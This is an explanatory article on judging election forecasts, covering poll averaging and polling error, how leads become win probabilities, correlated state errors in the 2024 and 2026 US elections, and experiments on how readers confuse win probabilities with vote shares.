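# Judging forecasts of close elections

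## What an election forecast says and where its uncertainty comes from

An election forecast estimates the result of an election before the votes are counted. Political scientists, news organisations, betting exchanges and independent websites all publish them. Some give only an expected share of the vote or number of seats. Many of the best-known also give a win probability, the chance that a candidate or party wins. Vote share and win probability are easy to confuse. A candidate expected to get 52 percent of the vote may have an 84 percent chance of winning, but that does not mean a landslide is coming.

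Forecasters with access to the same public polls can publish quite different chances for the same race. Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, compares forecasts made just before the US midterms of November 2026 (the elections to Congress halfway through a president's term). The website FiftyPlusOne gave the Democrats a 79 percent chance of winning the Senate, and Silver Bulletin, the site of the forecaster Nate Silver, gave them 82 percent. The exchanges Polymarket and Kalshi had 76 and 75.5 percent, and the magazine The Economist rated the chances about even.

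### Four kinds of forecast

A poll-based model is a computer program that turns surveys of voters into an expected result and a win probability. FiftyPlusOne and Silver Bulletin each run one.

Fundamentals models predict the vote from conditions other than polls of the race. For presidential elections, the usual inputs are economic growth and the president's approval rating, though approval is also measured by polls, so the distinction isn't strict. For Congress, FiftyPlusOne uses a seat's past presidential vote, incumbency, the candidates' experience in office, their fundraising and the incumbent's earlier results. The seat's past vote has the most influence on the prediction. Academic forecasters publish many such models in the journal *PS: Political Science & Politics*. *Forecasting the 2026 US Midterms* (Scott, 2026) reports that all the forecasters in the journal's 2026 special issue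 expected a Democratic House, and most expected a narrow Republican win in the Senate. The Democrats won the Senate by 56 seats to 44.

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract pays one dollar when the Democrats win the Senate and trades at 76 cents, readers can take the price as a probability of about 76 percent. Nobody has to explain the price, which reflects whatever the traders believe and have been reading.

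Expert analysts at the Cook Political Report, Inside Elections and Sabato's Crystal Ball rate each race on a scale from safe for one party, through toss-up, to safe for the other, without attaching a number. They talk to campaigns and hear about private polls, which gives them information that a model lacks. They also disagree. Arrieta-Kenna (2026), in *8 Senate Races the Forecasters Can't Agree On*, compared ten forecasters' ratings on the day of the 2026 election and found eight Senate races that they did not all rate for the same party. Early ratings also tend to lag. FiftyPlusOne found that in recent midterms, seats rated toss-up 180 days before the election ended an average of about 5 points in favour of the party out of power.

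In practice the four kinds overlap. By Election Day, FiftyPlusOne's House forecast is typically about half polls, 40 percent fundamentals and 10 percent ratings. Silver Bulletin also uses ratings, giving them a weight of about one-sixth in congressional races that have polls. Decision Desk HQ's *2026 Forecast Methodology* describes a model that combines fundamentals, polls and market prices. FiftyPlusOne leaves out market prices because traders read the models, so a model that used the prices would partly be using its own forecasts as input.

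### Averaging the polls

To turn polls into a win probability, a modeller averages them and estimates how far that average may be from the result. The modeller then simulates the election many times with errors of that size and counts how often each side wins.

Averaging polls takes a lot of judgment. Modellers give recent polls more weight. At FiftyPlusOne, a poll loses about 3 percent of its weight per day early in the campaign and 14 percent per day in the last two weeks. Modellers also correct for "house effects", the tendency of some firms' polls to favour one party by a few points more than other polls do. A firm with few polls may look partisan by chance, so FiftyPlusOne corrects for only half of the measured lean if a firm has five polls, but over 90 percent if it has fifty. It also shifts polls paid for by campaigns or partisan groups about 2 points towards the other side, and adjusts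 surveys of all registered voters to resemble surveys of likely voters.

Most House districts never get a public poll, so the modeller uses the national mood, each district's past votes and polls elsewhere to estimate what a poll would have found, and allows for a larger error.

### How far polls miss

Pollsters publish a margin of error with almost every poll. It covers one kind of uncertainty, sampling error, which arises because a second survey would by chance reach different voters and give a slightly different result. For a survey of 800 people, the textbook formula gives a margin of about 3.5 points either way on a candidate's share, and the margin narrows as the sample grows. But the formula assumes that the pollster drew respondents at random from the people who will vote, and no pollster can do that.

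Pollsters can't reach some voters because they aren't on any list the pollsters call from. Others refuse to take part, and if one candidate's supporters refuse more often, the sample will underrepresent them. The wording of a question can sway the answers. People change their minds after the interview, and the pollster has to guess which of them will vote. Scientific American's *Why Election Polling Has Become Less Reliable* reports that response rates have fallen from around 60 percent in the days of the landline telephone to around 1 percent now, even for the well-regarded New York Times/Siena poll. Pollsters compensate by weighting, which means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the expected electorate in age, race, education or past vote. The weights depend on assumptions, and competent pollsters make different ones.

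*Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of campaigns with the results of 608 state-level races between 1998 and 2014. The typical total error was about 3.5 points on a candidate's share of the two-party vote, roughly twice what sampling alone would produce. This figure is a root mean square, the square root of the average squared error, which works like a standard deviation. Intervals that should have contained the result 95 percent of the time did so for 73 percent of Senate polls, 74 percent of polls for governor and 88 percent of presidential polls.

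"Double the margin of error" is a handy summary of that paper but a poor general rule. A reader commenting on *Survey Statistics* (2026), a blog post about the finding, objected that bias does not shrink as samples grow, so a huge online poll can have a tiny reported margin of error and still be far off. Andrew Gelman, one of the paper's co-authors, agreed.

Polling error can be measured on a candidate's vote share or on the margin, the difference between the two candidates. Because each point one candidate gains is lost by the other, an error of 3.5 points on a share is an error of 7 points on the margin. Most published scorecards use the margin and report a plain average error, which is lower than the root mean square. Good Morning America reports an average error of 5.1 points for general-election polls for president, Senate and governor since 1998. Silver Bulletin's *So, how did the polls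 do in 2024?* reports 5.9 points, but includes presidential primaries, which are much harder to poll.

An average of many polls is more accurate than a single poll, but by less than the number of interviews would suggest. Averaging 25 polls of 800 people each cuts the standard deviation of the sampling error from 1.8 points of vote share to less than 0.4, but it doesn't reduce any error that all the polls share. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues estimate that this shared error is about 2 points of vote share in the average race for senator or governor, and a little over 1 point in presidential races. Forecasters use "polling error" to mean the remaining gap between the margin in the polling average and the margin in the result.

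### From a lead to a win probability

For a single race between two candidates, one formula turns an expected lead and an uncertainty into a win probability:

P(win) = Φ(expected lead ÷ standard deviation)

Φ is the normal distribution function, which gives the proportion of a bell curve that lies below a given value. The standard deviation measures how far the result may plausibly fall from the forecast. Under a bell curve, about two-thirds of results fall within one standard deviation of the forecast, and about 95% fall within two.

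Suppose a modeller expects a candidate to get 52 percent of the two-party vote, 2 points more than the 50 needed to win. If the standard deviation is also 2 points, the ratio is 1, and the probability of winning is Φ(1), or 0.84. Using the margin instead gives the same result, because the lead and the standard deviation both double to 4 points. The table keeps the expected share at 52 percent and changes only the standard deviation.

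| Standard deviation (points of vote share) | Range that should hold 95 percent of results | Win probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48 to 56 percent | 84 percent |
| 3 | 46 to 58 percent | 75 percent |
| 4 | 44 to 60 percent | 69 percent |
| 8 | 36 to 68 percent | 60 percent |

Two modellers can therefore read the polls the same way, both expect 52 percent, and still publish chances of 84 and 69 percent because they disagree about how wrong the polls could be. In a similar example from Silver Bulletin, a candidate 3 points ahead wins 88 percent of the time if the margin of error is 5 points, and 72 percent of the time if it is 10.

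A forecaster who wants to publish a win probability near 50 percent usually has to believe that the candidates are nearly level. Suppose a modeller thinks 84 percent is too bold and prefers 60 percent. As the last row of the table shows, widening the uncertainty produces that figure only with a standard deviation of 8 points, which treats 37 percent and 67 percent of the vote as realistic results in a close race. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the modeller would have to lower the expected share to about 50.5 percent.

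Past polls fit the formula fairly well. According to Silver Bulletin, polls since 1998 with a lead of under 3 points had the eventual winner ahead 56 percent of the time. The figure was almost 70 percent for leads of 3 to 6 points and 86 percent for leads of 6 to 10 points. For the midpoints of these ranges (1.5, 4.5 and 8 points), the formula gives 58, 74 and 87 percent, using the 7-point error for single polls.

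Modellers estimate the standard deviation from past misses, but there are few elections to measure. FiftyPlusOne ran its model retrospectively on every federal election since 2006 and collected about 100,000 errors, one for each seat in each week. Those errors come from only about ten elections, and errors within the same election tend to go in the same direction. FiftyPlusOne therefore uses a "fat-tailed" distribution, which gives extreme misses a higher probability than an ordinary bell curve does. Silver Bulletin also uses fat tails but trimmed them for 2026, reasoning that several more elections had passed without a huge outlier. Both choices are defensible, and the record is too short to show which is better. Forecasts also have to allow for more uncertainty months before the vote, when opinion can still change, and in races with few polls or many undecided voters.

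Forecasts can differ in the vote they expect as well as in the error they assume, so the expected vote is the first thing to compare. *Grappling with uncertainty in forecasting the 2024 U.S. presidential election* (Gelman, Goodrich and Han, 2024) describes a model for The Economist that, in early July 2024, gave the Republican 51 percent of the two-party vote and a three-in-four chance of victory. FiveThirtyEight, another forecasting site, had the race close to even. A reader who compared the two state by state found that FiveThirtyEight had the Democrat slightly ahead in Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Michigan, while The Economist had the Republican ahead there, so at least part of the gap came from the expected vote. A change of 10 points in win probability corresponds to only about 0.4 points of the national vote, according to a rule of thumb in *Why forecast an election that's too close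 to call?* (Gelman, 2024).

### Errors that states share

Control of the Senate or the presidency depends on many races. In a presidential election, the states and the District of Columbia choose the 538 electors who make up the Electoral College, and a candidate needs 270 of them to win. Nearly every state gives all its electors to the candidate who gets the most votes there, so a few close states can decide the outcome, and the winner sometimes loses the national popular vote.

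To forecast such a contest, a modeller needs to know each candidate's chance in each state and whether the polls are likely to miss in the same direction everywhere. Forecasters call that kind of miss correlated error.

A candidate's chance of winning an election depends on how strongly polling errors are correlated across states, even when the polls and the odds in each state stay the same. Suppose the favourite has a 75 percent chance in each of two states and needs to win only one, so the opponent must win both. If the errors in the two states are independent, the opponent's chance is 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6 percent, and the favourite's is about 94 percent. If the polls in both states always miss by the same amount, an error large enough to make the favourite lose one state makes them lose the other too, so the opponent's chance is 25 percent and the favourite's is 75 percent. With a correlation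 of 0.5, the favourite's chance is about 88 percent.

No simple formula can handle 50 states or 470 congressional races, so modellers run simulations. FiftyPlusOne simulates the election 40,000 times. In each run, it draws one random national error and shifts every race by that amount. For example, the draw might make the polls 3 points too Democratic everywhere. The program then adds smaller errors for the House or the Senate, for each region and state, for groups of similar districts and for each individual race. Silver Bulletin uses similar layers, including one for groups of voters, so in some runs the Democrats do better than expected with Hispanic voters and worse in the Northeast.

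A 79 percent chance of a Democratic Senate means that the Democrats won a majority in about 31,600 of the program's 40,000 runs. Running it a million times would make the decimals of the percentage more stable, but it would not change the assumptions about error.

The table below shows how much real polling errors tend to go in the same direction. Its figures come from *An Evaluation of the 2024 General Election Polls* (Pasek, Mercer and colleagues, 2025), a report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, and cover state-level presidential polls in the last two weeks of each campaign. The middle column ignores the direction of each poll's miss, while the right-hand column lets misses in opposite directions cancel.

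| Year | Average size of the error on the margin | Average error after opposite misses cancel |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 4.7 points | 1.7 too Republican |
| 2004 | 3.3 points | 1.1 too Democratic |
| 2008 | 3.5 points | 0.2 too Democratic |
| 2012 | 3.2 points | 1.9 too Republican |
| 2016 | 5.7 points | 3.3 too Democratic |
| 2020 | 4.8 points | 4.0 too Democratic |
| 2024 | 3.0 points | 2.6 too Democratic |

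In 2008 the polls' errors almost cancelled out. In 2024 the errors were smaller, but nearly all were in the same direction, so averaging the polls removed little of the error. Polls had by then overestimated the Democrats in three presidential elections in a row, and a modeller might have been tempted to subtract a few points from the Democrats' poll numbers in advance for 2026.

In 2026 the polls pointed to the right winners overall but understated the Democrats, according to *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026), written for the Pew Research Center. The Democrats beat their polling averages by 3.5 points, compared with a typical miss of 2.8 points in either direction since 1998, according to *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (Morris, 2026). They did better than the polls in 18 of 22 Senate races. If the polling errors had been independent and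 equally likely to favor either party, a split at least that lopsided, in either direction, would occur about once in 230 elections. The Democrats also won all six Senate races that the Cook Political Report had rated as toss-ups, according to *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026).

Morris attributes most of the 2026 miss to turnout. In Morris's own survey, the people who said they would definitely vote looked much like the real electorate in how they had voted in 2024 and how they meant to vote now. The error came from the likely-voter models, especially those that relied most on whether people had voted before. Morris concedes that this check cannot rule out every kind of skewed response, but it fits Shirani-Mehr and colleagues' explanation from years earlier that pollsters screen for likely voters in similar ways, so when an unexpected group turns out,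 most polls miss it together.

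## Why a toss-up forecast does not predict a narrow result

On the morning of the November 2024 US presidential election, the best-known forecasters gave Democrat Kamala Harris and Republican Donald Trump nearly equal chances. Trump won all seven swing states (the states either candidate could realistically win) and took 312 electoral votes to Harris's 226. Critics complained that forecasters had told everyone to expect a very close result. The complaint depends on the word "close", which people use to mean three different things.

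### Three meanings of "close"

People call a race close when the forecaster expects a small margin, when each candidate has a win probability near 50 percent, or when the final count shows a small margin. Forecasters can publish an expected margin and a win probability before the vote, but no one knows the actual margin until the votes are counted.

In a single race, a candidate has a 50 percent chance of winning when, and only when, the expected lead is zero. Zero divided by any standard deviation is zero, and Φ(0) is one half. So when a forecaster expects a tie, the standard deviation doesn't change the win probability, but it greatly affects how far apart the candidates are likely to finish.

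Take two forecasters, Anna and Carlos, who both expect a tie and both publish a 50 percent chance. Anna trusts the polls and uses a standard deviation of 1 point on the margin. Carlos remembers some bad misses and uses 4 points. If both assume a bell curve, their forecasts work out like this:

| | Anna (1 point) | Carlos (4 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Win probability for each candidate | 50 percent | 50 percent |
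| Average lead of the winner, whoever it is | 0.8 points | 3.2 points |
| Chance of a margin under half a point | 38 percent | 10 percent |
| Chance of a margin under 1 point | 68 percent | 20 percent |
| Chance of a margin above 3 points | 0.3 percent | 45 percent |

Anna predicts a narrow result. Carlos thinks a margin above 3 points is more than twice as likely as a margin under 1 point. His average forecast is a tie only because possible big wins for each side cancel out. Recent polling supports Carlos, since the polling error shared across states was more than 3 points in both 2016 and 2020.

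A forecaster can also be confident about the winner and expect a narrow result. A forecaster who expects a lead of 2 points, with a standard deviation of 1 point, gives the leader a 98 percent chance of winning and puts the chance of a final margin under 3 points at 84 percent. Carlos, who has no idea who will win, puts the chance of a margin that small at only 55 percent.

Even odds in a presidential election don't necessarily mean an expected tie in the national vote. The swing states of 2024 leaned slightly more Republican than the country, so Harris needed a national lead to have an even chance in the Electoral College. She needed to lead by 2.1 points, according to 538's *Trump and Harris are both a normal polling error away from a blowout* (2024). Around that level, small changes in the vote greatly affect the chance of winning. In Silver Bulletin's *55/45 is a really close race*, published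 about four weeks before the election, Harris had a 28 percent chance of winning if she led nationally by 2 to 3 points and a 59 percent chance if she led by 3 to 4.

### What the forecasters published in 2024

Silver Bulletin's last forecast was almost exactly a coin flip. Nate Silver simulated the election 80,000 times. The newspaper Dawn reported that Harris won 40,012 of the simulations and Trump won 39,718. The remaining 270 were ties in the Electoral College, which the House of Representatives would probably have settled in Trump's favour.

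*538's final forecasts for the 2024 election* (Morris, 2024) gave Harris 50 chances in 100 of winning and Trump 49. The Economist had Harris ahead by 56 to 43, according to MNI's *US elections DDHQ leans slightly to Trump in final forecast*. The website CNalysis gave Harris almost 70 percent, while prices on Polymarket and other exchanges implied a chance above 60 percent for Trump. Split Ticket's *Our Final Forecast* (2024) gave Harris 53 percent and noted that a 47 percent chance is not very different in practice.

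The expected margins were small too. In 538's final polling averages, Trump led by 2.1 points in Arizona, 0.9 in North Carolina, 0.8 in Georgia and 0.3 in Nevada. Harris led by 1.0 point in both Wisconsin and Michigan and by 0.2 in Pennsylvania.

538's modellers were in Carlos's position, although someone who read only those averages might have expected seven very close results. The modellers drew polling errors from a fat-tailed distribution with a spread of 3.8 points on the margin, which gave the polls a 62 percent chance of missing by more than 2 points in one direction or the other. Two points was about the largest lead either candidate had in any of the seven states.

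Six days before the election, 538 explained that if the polls underestimated Harris by 4 points everywhere, she would win all seven swing states and 319 electoral votes. If they underestimated Trump by 4 points, he would win all seven and 312 electoral votes. The model gave a 60 percent chance that the winner would get more than 300 electoral votes, which Harris could do with five of the seven states and Trump with six. The House forecast was similar. Its middle outcome was a one-seat Democratic majority, but Morris gave about a one in two chance that one party would win a double-digit majority.

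Other writers gave the same warning. Rogers, in *The US election polls are close. The results might not be*, worried in The New York Times that a lopsided result would feed distrust of the polls and the electoral process among people who expected tiny margins. Wang (2024), in *A final snapshot and House prediction*, calculated that a shift of 0.3 points would turn the state polls into an electoral tie. By Wang's measure, polls had missed by about 1.5 points in 2016, so Wang expected the outcome to be less close than the polls. If 1.5 points is the standard deviation of a bell curve centred on the 2024 polls, the result had about a 16 percent chance of falling within 0.3 points of a tie.

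Wang was right about the size of the gap but not its direction. Wang took the results of special elections, which fill seats that become vacant between general elections, as a sign that the polls were underestimating the Democrats. Fully adjusting for this would have given Harris 308 to 319 electoral votes. Silver's gut feeling favoured Trump, according to Salon, but Silver told readers to place no value on it.

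The polls were off by about 2.5 points nationally and 2 points in the average swing state, according to Silver Bulletin's *Polling is becoming more of an art than a science*. These errors were typical or slightly smaller than usual, but nearly all of them favoured the same candidate. Trump won 312 electoral votes, the same total as in 538's example.

Whether the 2024 result was narrow depends on whether one counts popular or electoral votes. ECU's *Dr. Lockerbie's 2024 Presidential Election Forecast* reports that Harris received 49.19 percent of the national two-party vote, about 1.6 points behind Trump, which is a small margin by historical standards. But Trump won 58 percent of the electoral votes, because nearly every state gives all of its electoral votes to the statewide winner.

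### How likely was a sweep?

A sweep of seven evenly matched states would be very unlikely if each state were a separate coin flip. Trump and Harris would each have a (1/2)⁷, or 1 in 128, chance of winning all seven, so the chance of a sweep by either candidate would be 1 in 64, or about 1.6 percent.

Silver's final model put it at 34 percent, over twenty times as high, because the model allowed for errors that states share. The table below shows how much that assumption matters. Its second and third rows both use 538's final polling averages and a bell curve of errors with a standard deviation of 3.8 points in every state. They differ only in whether the states' errors are independent or identical.

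| Assumption | Trump wins all seven | Harris wins all seven | Either sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven independent coin flips | 0.8 percent | 0.8 percent | 1.6 percent |
| 538's averages, independent errors | 1.0 percent | 0.4 percent | 1.4 percent |
| 538's averages, the same error everywhere | 40 percent | 29 percent | 69 percent |
| Silver Bulletin's final model | 20 percent | 14 percent | 34 percent |

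In the row with identical errors, any miss of more than 1 point in Trump's favour would give him all seven swing states, because his worst were Wisconsin and Michigan, where Harris led by 1 point. A Harris sweep was less likely because she needed a miss of more than 2.1 points to gain Arizona. Real errors are partly shared across states and partly local, so a sensible model should give a figure between 1.4 and 69 percent.

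In Silver Bulletin's *The 128 paths to the White House*, Silver discussed the possible combinations of results in seven states while the campaign was still under way. In a run of 70,000 simulations, Harris swept the swing states 15,273 times and Trump 13,912 times, according to The New York Sun's *Vice President Harris Poised for Swing State Sweep*. One candidate or the other swept them in about 42 percent of the simulations.

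The average of a two-sided forecast like this one is a poor guide to what will happen. Salon reported Silver's final prediction for the Electoral College as 271 votes for Harris and 267 for Trump. The 271 was an average across simulations, many of which gave one candidate or the other more than 300 votes, so it was not a forecast of a finish as tight as George W. Bush's win over Al Gore in 2000.

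### Silver's most frequent map

Soon after the election, Silver defended the forecast in *The model exactly predicted the most likely election map* (2024). Trump's sweep of the swing states was the most common combination in the final simulations, occurring in 20 percent of them. The most common electoral total, 312 votes for Trump, occurred in 6 percent. The most common map matched the result in every state, the District of Columbia and the congressional districts that choose their own electors. Silver said this showed the value of modelling how errors in different states are correlated.

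A forecaster who used the same polls but treated errors in different states as independent would have given a Trump sweep a probability of about 1 percent. Silver gave it 20 percent, so the sweep favours his model by a likelihood ratio of about 20. This is decent evidence against independent errors, although earlier elections had already made independence hard to defend.

The sweep is much weaker evidence that Silver had the amount of correlation right. As the table shows, a modeller who assumed the same error in every state would have given the sweep a probability of about 40 percent, twice Silver's figure, and so would have scored better than Silver on this event. Yet that assumption was wrong. Silver noted that the polls were more accurate in the swing states than in safely Democratic ones.

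The defence also doesn't show that 50 percent was the right chance for Trump. If every state in Silver's model moved a point towards Trump and the correlations stayed the same, Trump would become a clear favourite and a Trump sweep would be even more common. The observed map is therefore compatible with Silver having underrated Trump, and it would have fitted a forecast more confident of a Trump win better.

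This map came up so often partly because the Electoral College turns many different polling errors into the same result. Shifting 538's final averages towards Trump by anything from just over 1 point to 4 points in every state gives him all seven swing states but no other state where Harris led, for a total of 312 electoral votes. A similar range of errors in the other direction gives Harris 319. Which sweep comes up more often depends on small leads in the polls, and in the earlier run of 70,000 simulations it was Harris's. If she had won that way, Silver could have offered nearly the same defence, citing the second most common outcome instead of the most common.

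Even the most common electoral total appeared in only 6 percent of the simulations. A reader who shared Silver's post on a discussion forum wondered whether the result vindicated the model's correlations or counted against its lack of confidence. The reader concluded that the correlations could be sound even if the data were too poor to support a firmer prediction. That seems right, but it is a smaller claim than the title of Silver's post suggests.

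### Did the forecasters give up?

The computer scientist Ben Recht and the humanities scholar Leif Weatherby drew a much harsher lesson, writing that 2024 was the year forecasters "gave up". In March 2025 the statistician Andrew Gelman, who had worked on The Economist's forecast and so had a stake, replied that Recht and Weatherby were attacking forecasters for claims forecasters had never made.

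Recht and Weatherby pointed out that on the day before the election, the candidates were within a point of each other in six swing states in The New York Times's polling averages. The Times had Harris ahead nationally by 49 to 48, another poll average had an exact tie, and Silver had the odds at 50-50. Gelman did not dispute any of these numbers.

Recht and Weatherby treated a 50-50 forecast as a refusal to predict, but Gelman compared it to a bookmaker offering even odds on two well-matched teams, or a weather service announcing a 50 percent chance of rain. A commenter on Gelman's blog objected that anyone can get a 50 percent forecast from a coin, without any knowledge. Gelman answered with the example of a hypothetical professional basketball player who makes 75 percent of shots from 15 feet, 60 percent from 20 feet and 40 percent from 30 feet. An estimate of 50 percent from 25 feet then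 gives a coach useful information, because it comes from a method that gives different answers at different distances.

By that test, the forecasters had not given up. On the morning 538 put the presidential race at 50 to 49, Morris reported a 92 percent chance of a Republican Senate and a 93 percent chance that Montana's Democratic senator would lose. The Economist's presidential forecast had favoured Trump by three to one in July. Before the election, Gelman made a related point in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts* (2024), arguing against academics who compared forecasting with random guessing. Gelman wrote that it would have been ridiculous to treat the elections of 1984 or 1996 as coin flips, and that forecasters predict margins as well as winners.

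Recht and Weatherby next claimed that, whatever happened, the result "was supposed to be razor thin." This is false as a description of the models. Gelman quoted Silver, who had explained a couple of weeks before the vote that a normal polling error of about 3 points could give one candidate all seven swing states. Gelman also quoted Morris, whose article had "blowout" in its headline.

It is less unfair as a description of what an ordinary reader might have picked up, because forecasters wrote some headlines and opening paragraphs that blurred the difference between even odds and a narrow result, though they also explained it. In September the same site had published 538's *This could be the closest presidential election since 1876*. The headline referred to one possible path to a 270 to 268 result. Further down, the article explained that even odds did not rule out a big win, and put the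 chance of a popular-vote margin above 10 points at one in six. The final forecast contained the warning about a sweep, but it too began by suggesting that the race might be the closest in over a century.

Recht and Weatherby then argued that Trump's sweep was exactly what forecasters should have been able to tell the public, "at least in the aggregate". They put "close" in quotation marks, as if the sweep had shown that the race wasn't close. Gelman replied that it was, since Trump led the popular vote by less than 2 points and a swing of 2 points would have changed the winner. Forecasters had also said openly that either candidate could sweep.

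If Recht and Weatherby wanted forecasters to say which candidate would sweep, they were asking for more than polls with typical errors of 2 or 3 points could provide. Forecasters may still have been able to do better by using other data. Gelman credited the forecaster Harry Crane, who added party registration and early voting to the polls and made Trump about a 2-to-1 favourite. Silver had called 50-50 "the only responsible forecast" in October. Crane's forecast suggests that Silver's claim was too strong, although one win for a 2-to-1 favourite doesn't prove that Crane's method works.

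Finally, Recht and Weatherby attacked polling itself, saying that low response rates and statistical corrections had made polls "useless". Recht added in a comment, "If you can't randomly sample, you shouldn't survey." Gelman answered that pollsters have never had true random samples of voters. The old Gallup polls filled quotas of different kinds of people, which relies on the same sort of assumption as modern weighting, and the final polls of 1948 and 1980 also missed badly. An error of 2 or 3 points is good enough for many purposes, but not for predicting the winner when the candidates are closer together than that.

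Gelman conceded that the wider industry produces too many polls. Gelman also said that forecasters gained a reputation for precision in 2008, when polling errors happened to be small, that they could not maintain. People who had learned to expect forecasts to get 49 of 50 states right had some reason to be disappointed by a toss-up forecast.

### What a reader can do with 50-50

A forecast can be honest but useless, which is a better objection to the 2024 forecasts than the claim that they promised a tiny margin. Political Wire's *What's the Point of Election Forecasts* (2024) quotes a New York Times article, published soon after the vote, on the question of what readers gained from models that showed the same tight race as the polls. One of Gelman's commenters said a newspaper columnist could have written "too close to call" without any statistics.

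Gelman accepted that for 2024 the two were about equally useful, at least for predicting the winner. On this view, a model is more useful in other years. In 1988, columnists blamed a bad campaign for the Democratic candidate Michael Dukakis losing his lead, while political scientists had said all along that George H. W. Bush was the favourite. A method's 80 percent forecasts are informative only if the method can also give 50 percent in some years.

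Another commenter argued that the comparison with weather fails because people can prepare for a storm, whereas the public does nothing differently whether a candidate's chance is 51 or 99 percent. Gelman replied that plenty of people find the distinction useful. The commenter has a point about most voters, who will vote the same way regardless. But a company whose plans depend on tax or trade policy should prepare for one government if the chance is 99 percent and for either government if it is 51. Gamblers can also act on an even forecast if the betting odds are not even. The markets put Trump's chance above 60 percent, so someone who fully trusted Silver's model would have bet on Harris and lost. Silver had warned that bets like these lose almost half the time.

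The win probability is also only one of the numbers in a forecast. Suppose an election official has to hire staff for a recount if the margin falls below half a point. Anna's forecast gives that a 38 percent chance and Carlos's gives it 10 percent, so the official should probably hire in advance based on Anna's forecast and might reasonably wait based on Carlos's. If both forecasters publish only "50 percent", the official can't tell the two forecasts apart.

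## How readers judge conflicting forecasts

Just before the 2026 midterms, forecasts gave the Democrats anywhere from a 50 to an 82 percent chance of winning the Senate. To rank these forecasts, a reader had to understand what each one claimed and, after the vote, decide which fitted the result best. In experiments, people without statistical training make fairly predictable mistakes at both steps.

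### Mistaking a chance for a vote share

Some readers mistake an 87 percent chance of winning for a very large lead because they know percentages from polls. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, tested this on 4,151 members of a Pew Research Center survey panel. Each person read about an invented Senate race between candidate A, who shared the reader's views, and candidate B, who did not. The researchers then showed each person a randomly chosen forecast for candidate A, which could put A anywhere from clearly behind to clearly ahead. Some people saw an expected share of the vote, some a win probability and some both. The most favourable forecast was 55 percent of the vote, which the researchers matched with an 87 percent chance of winning.

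People who saw the 55 percent share expected candidate A to get 56.5 percent of the vote, on average. People who saw the 87 percent chance expected 64.6 percent, which would be a landslide. Some of them had copied the chance of winning as their estimate of the vote share. In the group that saw only a win probability, 8.6 percent gave a vote share within a point of it. Across the experiment, 38 percent of people gave the same number for the candidate's vote share and chance of winning. Nearly half of those answered 50 to both, though, which can be right when a race is even.

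The researchers also asked how likely candidate A was to win, and this time people's answers were too low. Those who had just read that the chance was 87 percent put it at 69.9 percent, on average. That doesn't fit with the average estimate of A's vote share, 64.6 percent. By the formula for a single race, a candidate with that expected share has a 70 percent chance of winning only if the standard deviation is 28 points, which would make 37 percent and 92 percent of the vote both unremarkable results.

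Readers who mistake win probabilities for vote shares greatly overestimate small disagreements between forecasters. Two win probabilities 10 points apart may reflect a difference of less than half a point in the expected vote, but these readers will think the forecasters disagree about a tenth of the electorate.

The experiment's two formats didn't match exactly. An 87 percent chance of winning for a candidate forecast to get 55 percent of the vote implies a standard deviation of about 4.4 points. But half of the people who saw a vote share also saw a margin of error of 2 points, and a candidate at 55 percent, give or take 2, is almost certain to win. This mismatch probably didn't cause the results, because the margin of error made no difference to people's answers. Still, a cleaner test would give people everything they need to convert one format into the other.

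### One forecast in two formats

Oleg Urminsky, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, and two colleagues ran such a test after first trying the question on real forecasts. In five rounds between August and November 2016, they showed 1,244 people either Hillary Clinton's chance of beating Donald Trump or her expected share of the vote, both from FiveThirtyEight (Urminsky, Shen and Nero, 2018, *High Chances and Close Margins*). Each person then estimated the other figure. Because the question was about the website's prediction, people's own hopes should have affected their answers less.

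| What people saw, on average | What they estimated | FiveThirtyEight's figure | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 75.4 percent chance of a Clinton win | Clinton's vote share | 52.5 percent | 60.6 percent |
| A 52.7 percent vote share for Clinton | Clinton's chance of winning | 74.1 percent | 59.3 percent |

If one website had published only Clinton's chance of winning and another only her predicted share of the vote, many readers would have thought the first was far more confident that she would win, even though both sites were publishing the same forecast.

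In the cleaner test, 197 people read about a jar of 99 marbles, each red or green. Every possible number of red marbles was equally likely, and someone had drawn a marble 20 times, putting it back each time. A statistician then calculated the chance that most of the marbles were red and the expected lead of red over green. If 12 of the 20 draws were red, for example, the chance was 81 percent and the expected lead was 18 marbles. People saw one of these figures and estimated the other, with a bonus for accuracy. They had enough information to work out the exact answer, but in all four examples they overestimated the lead when they saw the chance and underestimated the chance when they saw the lead.

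The format also changed how people bet. Urminsky and colleagues let 418 people bet up to 5 dollars on a basketball game. When one team had a 91 percent chance of winning and was expected to win by 14 points, people who saw the percentage bet 2.39 dollars more on the favourite than on the underdog, while those who saw the points bet 1.62 dollars more. When the favourite had a 56 percent chance of winning, the format made no significant difference.

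Urminsky concluded that a forecast's format matters little in close elections. That holds when the win probability is near 50 percent, as it was for most forecasters in November 2024. It applies less well to 2016, when Clinton's expected vote share was close to half but her chance of winning was about three in four. Gelman (2020) pointed out in *So, what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout?* that 60 percent of the vote would be a landslide like Ronald Reagan's in 1984.

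Gelman also thinks readers' poor intuition is only part of the problem. For example, journalists used to describe a candidate on 52 percent with an 84 percent chance of winning as in a "statistical dead heat", because the lead is smaller than the margin of error. Both descriptions follow from the same polls, and even someone who understands probability perfectly has to get used to that.

### Do win probabilities keep voters at home?

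If readers mistake a likely win for a landslide, some may decide their vote isn't needed. After her defeat, Clinton recalled people who apologised for not voting because they had thought she would win without them.

Westwood and colleagues tested the idea with a game. They gave 1,171 people 15 dollars each and assigned them to one of two teams in each of five rounds. Voting cost 1 dollar and, according to the instructions, raised the team's chance of winning. Each member of the winning team gained 2 dollars, and each member of the losing team lost 2. Before deciding whether to vote, everyone saw a randomly drawn vote share and win probability for their team.

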